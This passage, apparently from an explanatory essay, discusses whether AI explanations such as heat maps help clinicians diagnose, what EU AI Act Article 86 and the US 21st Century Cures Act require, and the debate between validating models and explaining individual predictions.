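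Two recent experiments found that explanations improved diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the system's prediction and 82.7% when the system also named and located features that dermatologists look for. However, everyone saw the images with only predictions first and then again with explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Results also varied between dermatologists: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

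In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different kinds of help from GPT-4, a language model now well out of date. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's mistakes.

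Their results only partly support this. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with the reasoning (30.4%) and without it (30.6%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it was not significant among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

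### What the law asks for

Explanations could help to satisfy legal provisions in both the EU and the US, but those provisions protect different people. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

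The right covers uses listed in the act's Annex III, including emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under a separate part of the act, which deals with regulated products such as medical devices, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. The right probably wouldn't cover a model like the one for hip replacements if it only advised a family doctor, but it could if a public health service in the EU used the model to decide who was eligible for surgery.

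Under the act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. The right depends on a system being high-risk, so a delay could also affect when patients can use it in practice, and hospitals need to check the amended text.

An individual explanation could meet part of Article 86's requirements by showing which entries in a patient's record influenced the score. A heat map alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether a doctor reviewed the score, how much weight the score carried or what else affected the decision. It may also leave out relevant entries. Standard Grad-CAM omits those that lowered the score, and a patient refused surgery because of a low risk score would want to know what they were.

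The US provision concerns health professionals rather than patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A company can instead have its software regulated as a device, so the Act doesn't create a general duty to explain. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs, so a model of brain scans, tissue slides or heart recordings wouldn't qualify even with good explanations.

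A model that uses only coded health records might qualify, and an individual explanation could help a doctor review its recommendations. But a heat map shows only what influenced the model, not whether the model was right to rely on it. A doctor who learns that an anti-inflammatory prescription contributed 20% to a patient's score doesn't know what evidence supports that link, which patients the model learned from, or how often it is wrong for similar patients. The doctor would also need that information to review the recommendation independently.

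Malcom and Smith report that US Food and Drug Administration guidance has called for AI models' logic to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Ud Din and colleagues object to the assumption behind rules that require explanations for safety. They found no evidence that just any explanation makes AI safer.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations of single cases can't do what people expect of them. A heat map may show which part of a lung influenced a prediction, but not what in that part mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked for. Graph explanations have the same gap, since a high score for lead V2 doesn't show which feature of its signal mattered. Ghassemi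 and colleagues still see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models, but they would rather see thorough validation, meaning tests on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. Medicine already accepts some drugs on this basis, because trials show that they work even though nobody fully understands how.

Others argue that doctors need explanations to review individual predictions. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical decision support, notes that clinicians mainly need to understand single predictions, not the whole model. Johnson and colleagues consider interpretability essential in clinical decisions and suggest that graphs of medical knowledge can help by relating a model's output to what doctors already know. This view also has some experimental support. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians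 better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. However, the review also lists that study among those in which people relied too much on AI.

Validation can't show whether every individual prediction is right, because it measures performance across groups. A model may be right for 90% of patients and still fail for those with a rare combination of diseases, who may be too few for a test to detect the problem. An explanation gives the doctor a chance to notice that a prediction leaves out something important, as in the case of the woman with pneumonia in Tang and colleagues' study of readmissions.

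But the trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows that doctors often miss that chance, even when the heat map points to the wrong part of the image. Jabbour and colleagues recommend looking for bias through careful validation before a hospital starts using a model. The ECG study by Maurer and colleagues supports this advice, because tests on a second population exposed errors that the average maps for heart attacks did not show.
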